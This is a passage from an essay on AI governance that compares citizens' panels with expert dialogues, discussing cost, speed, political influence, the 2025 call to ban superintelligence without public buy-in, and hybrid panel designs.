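A good citizens' panel is expensive, but expert dialogues cost a similar enough amount that price is a poor reason to prefer experts. Climate Assembly UK, which House of Commons committees commissioned, brought 108 people together for six weekends in 2020 and cost about £520,000. Open Philanthropy's two grants to the Safe AI Forum came to about $1.17 million, but that money supported an organisation rather than a single event.

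Citizens' panels usually respond more slowly than experts. The London scientists could respond to Claude Mythos within two weeks because they already knew the subject. Recruiting a panel by lottery usually takes months, and its members then need time to learn. Panels also could not easily do the work of the Brookings and Tsinghua teams, because discussing how two armies might misread each other requires specialists whom both governments trust.

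Governments have adopted little of what either expert dialogues or citizens' panels have recommended on AI. Citizens' assemblies on other subjects have had more influence when a legislature promised in advance to respond. Ireland's parliament required the government to answer each recommendation of the assembly that began work in 2016. That assembly recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, a parliamentary committee examined its report, and voters approved the change in a referendum in 2018. Being chosen by lottery gave the members a claim to speak for the public, but the promised reply did at least as much to make politicians listen. Expert dialogues could ask for the same promise, but none has received it so far.

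### Scientists ask for public consent

In October 2025 the IDAIS scientists Bengio, Hinton and Russell signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would stay until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The second condition gave the public a formal role in the scientists' demands. People with very different politics also signed, including Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

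The newer condition goes further than the Venice statement, which gave the public no such role. The public could refuse a system even if all scientists agreed it was safe, perhaps because people did not want to lose their jobs. This addresses much of the philosophical objection to rule by experts.

The statement doesn't define strong buy-in or say who would measure it. Suppose 60% of Americans and 80% of Indians approved, while 70% of Germans were opposed. A superintelligent system would affect all of them, and both supporters and opponents could claim that the condition favored their position. The result would also depend on how the question was worded, since people might reject "AI that could replace us" and accept "AI that could cure cancer", even if both described the same system.

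With the statement, the institute published a poll, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October. The institute reported that 64% wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or wanted none at all. A campaign group paid for this poll, but the independent polls of 2026 make the result believable. Those polls suggest that public buy-in doesn't exist in the United States today, whatever threshold one picks. A poll is still a weak way to give consent to something so consequential, because most respondents will have thought about it for less than a minute. A large citizens' panel followed by a vote in an elected legislature would be more convincing.

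### Letting citizens set the questions

The two formats have different strengths, so some proposals combine them. The People's Panel suggested that scientists, companies and civil society should supply evidence while citizens deliberate. The German-speaking region of Belgium has had a permanent version for general politics since 2019. A council of 24 citizens chosen by lottery picks the topics, separate citizens' assemblies study them, and the regional parliament must discuss the results. This gives citizens the control over the agenda that critics say the public lacks in expert dialogues.

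For AI, a panel could start by ranking the harms it most wants to prevent. Experts would respond with options, their costs and how confident they are, and could add dangers the members had never heard of. The panel would then meet again to choose among the options, and the government would have to reply by a fixed date. Under the London plan for early access, for example, computer scientists could work out how long to delay a release, and a panel could say which defenders should get help first.

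A standing panel would also deal with part of the speed problem. If its members served for a year and already knew the basics, they could meet online within days of an event like the Mythos announcement. They would become less typical of the public as they learned, so organisers would need to replace some of them regularly.

Citizens' panels work less well across borders. An American panel could tell its government which AI incidents the public should hear about before officials settle the reporting rules with China. Chinese citizens would need a comparable way to disagree with their own government. Without one, a joint US–China panel would seem to show public consent in both countries when at most one public had really consented.
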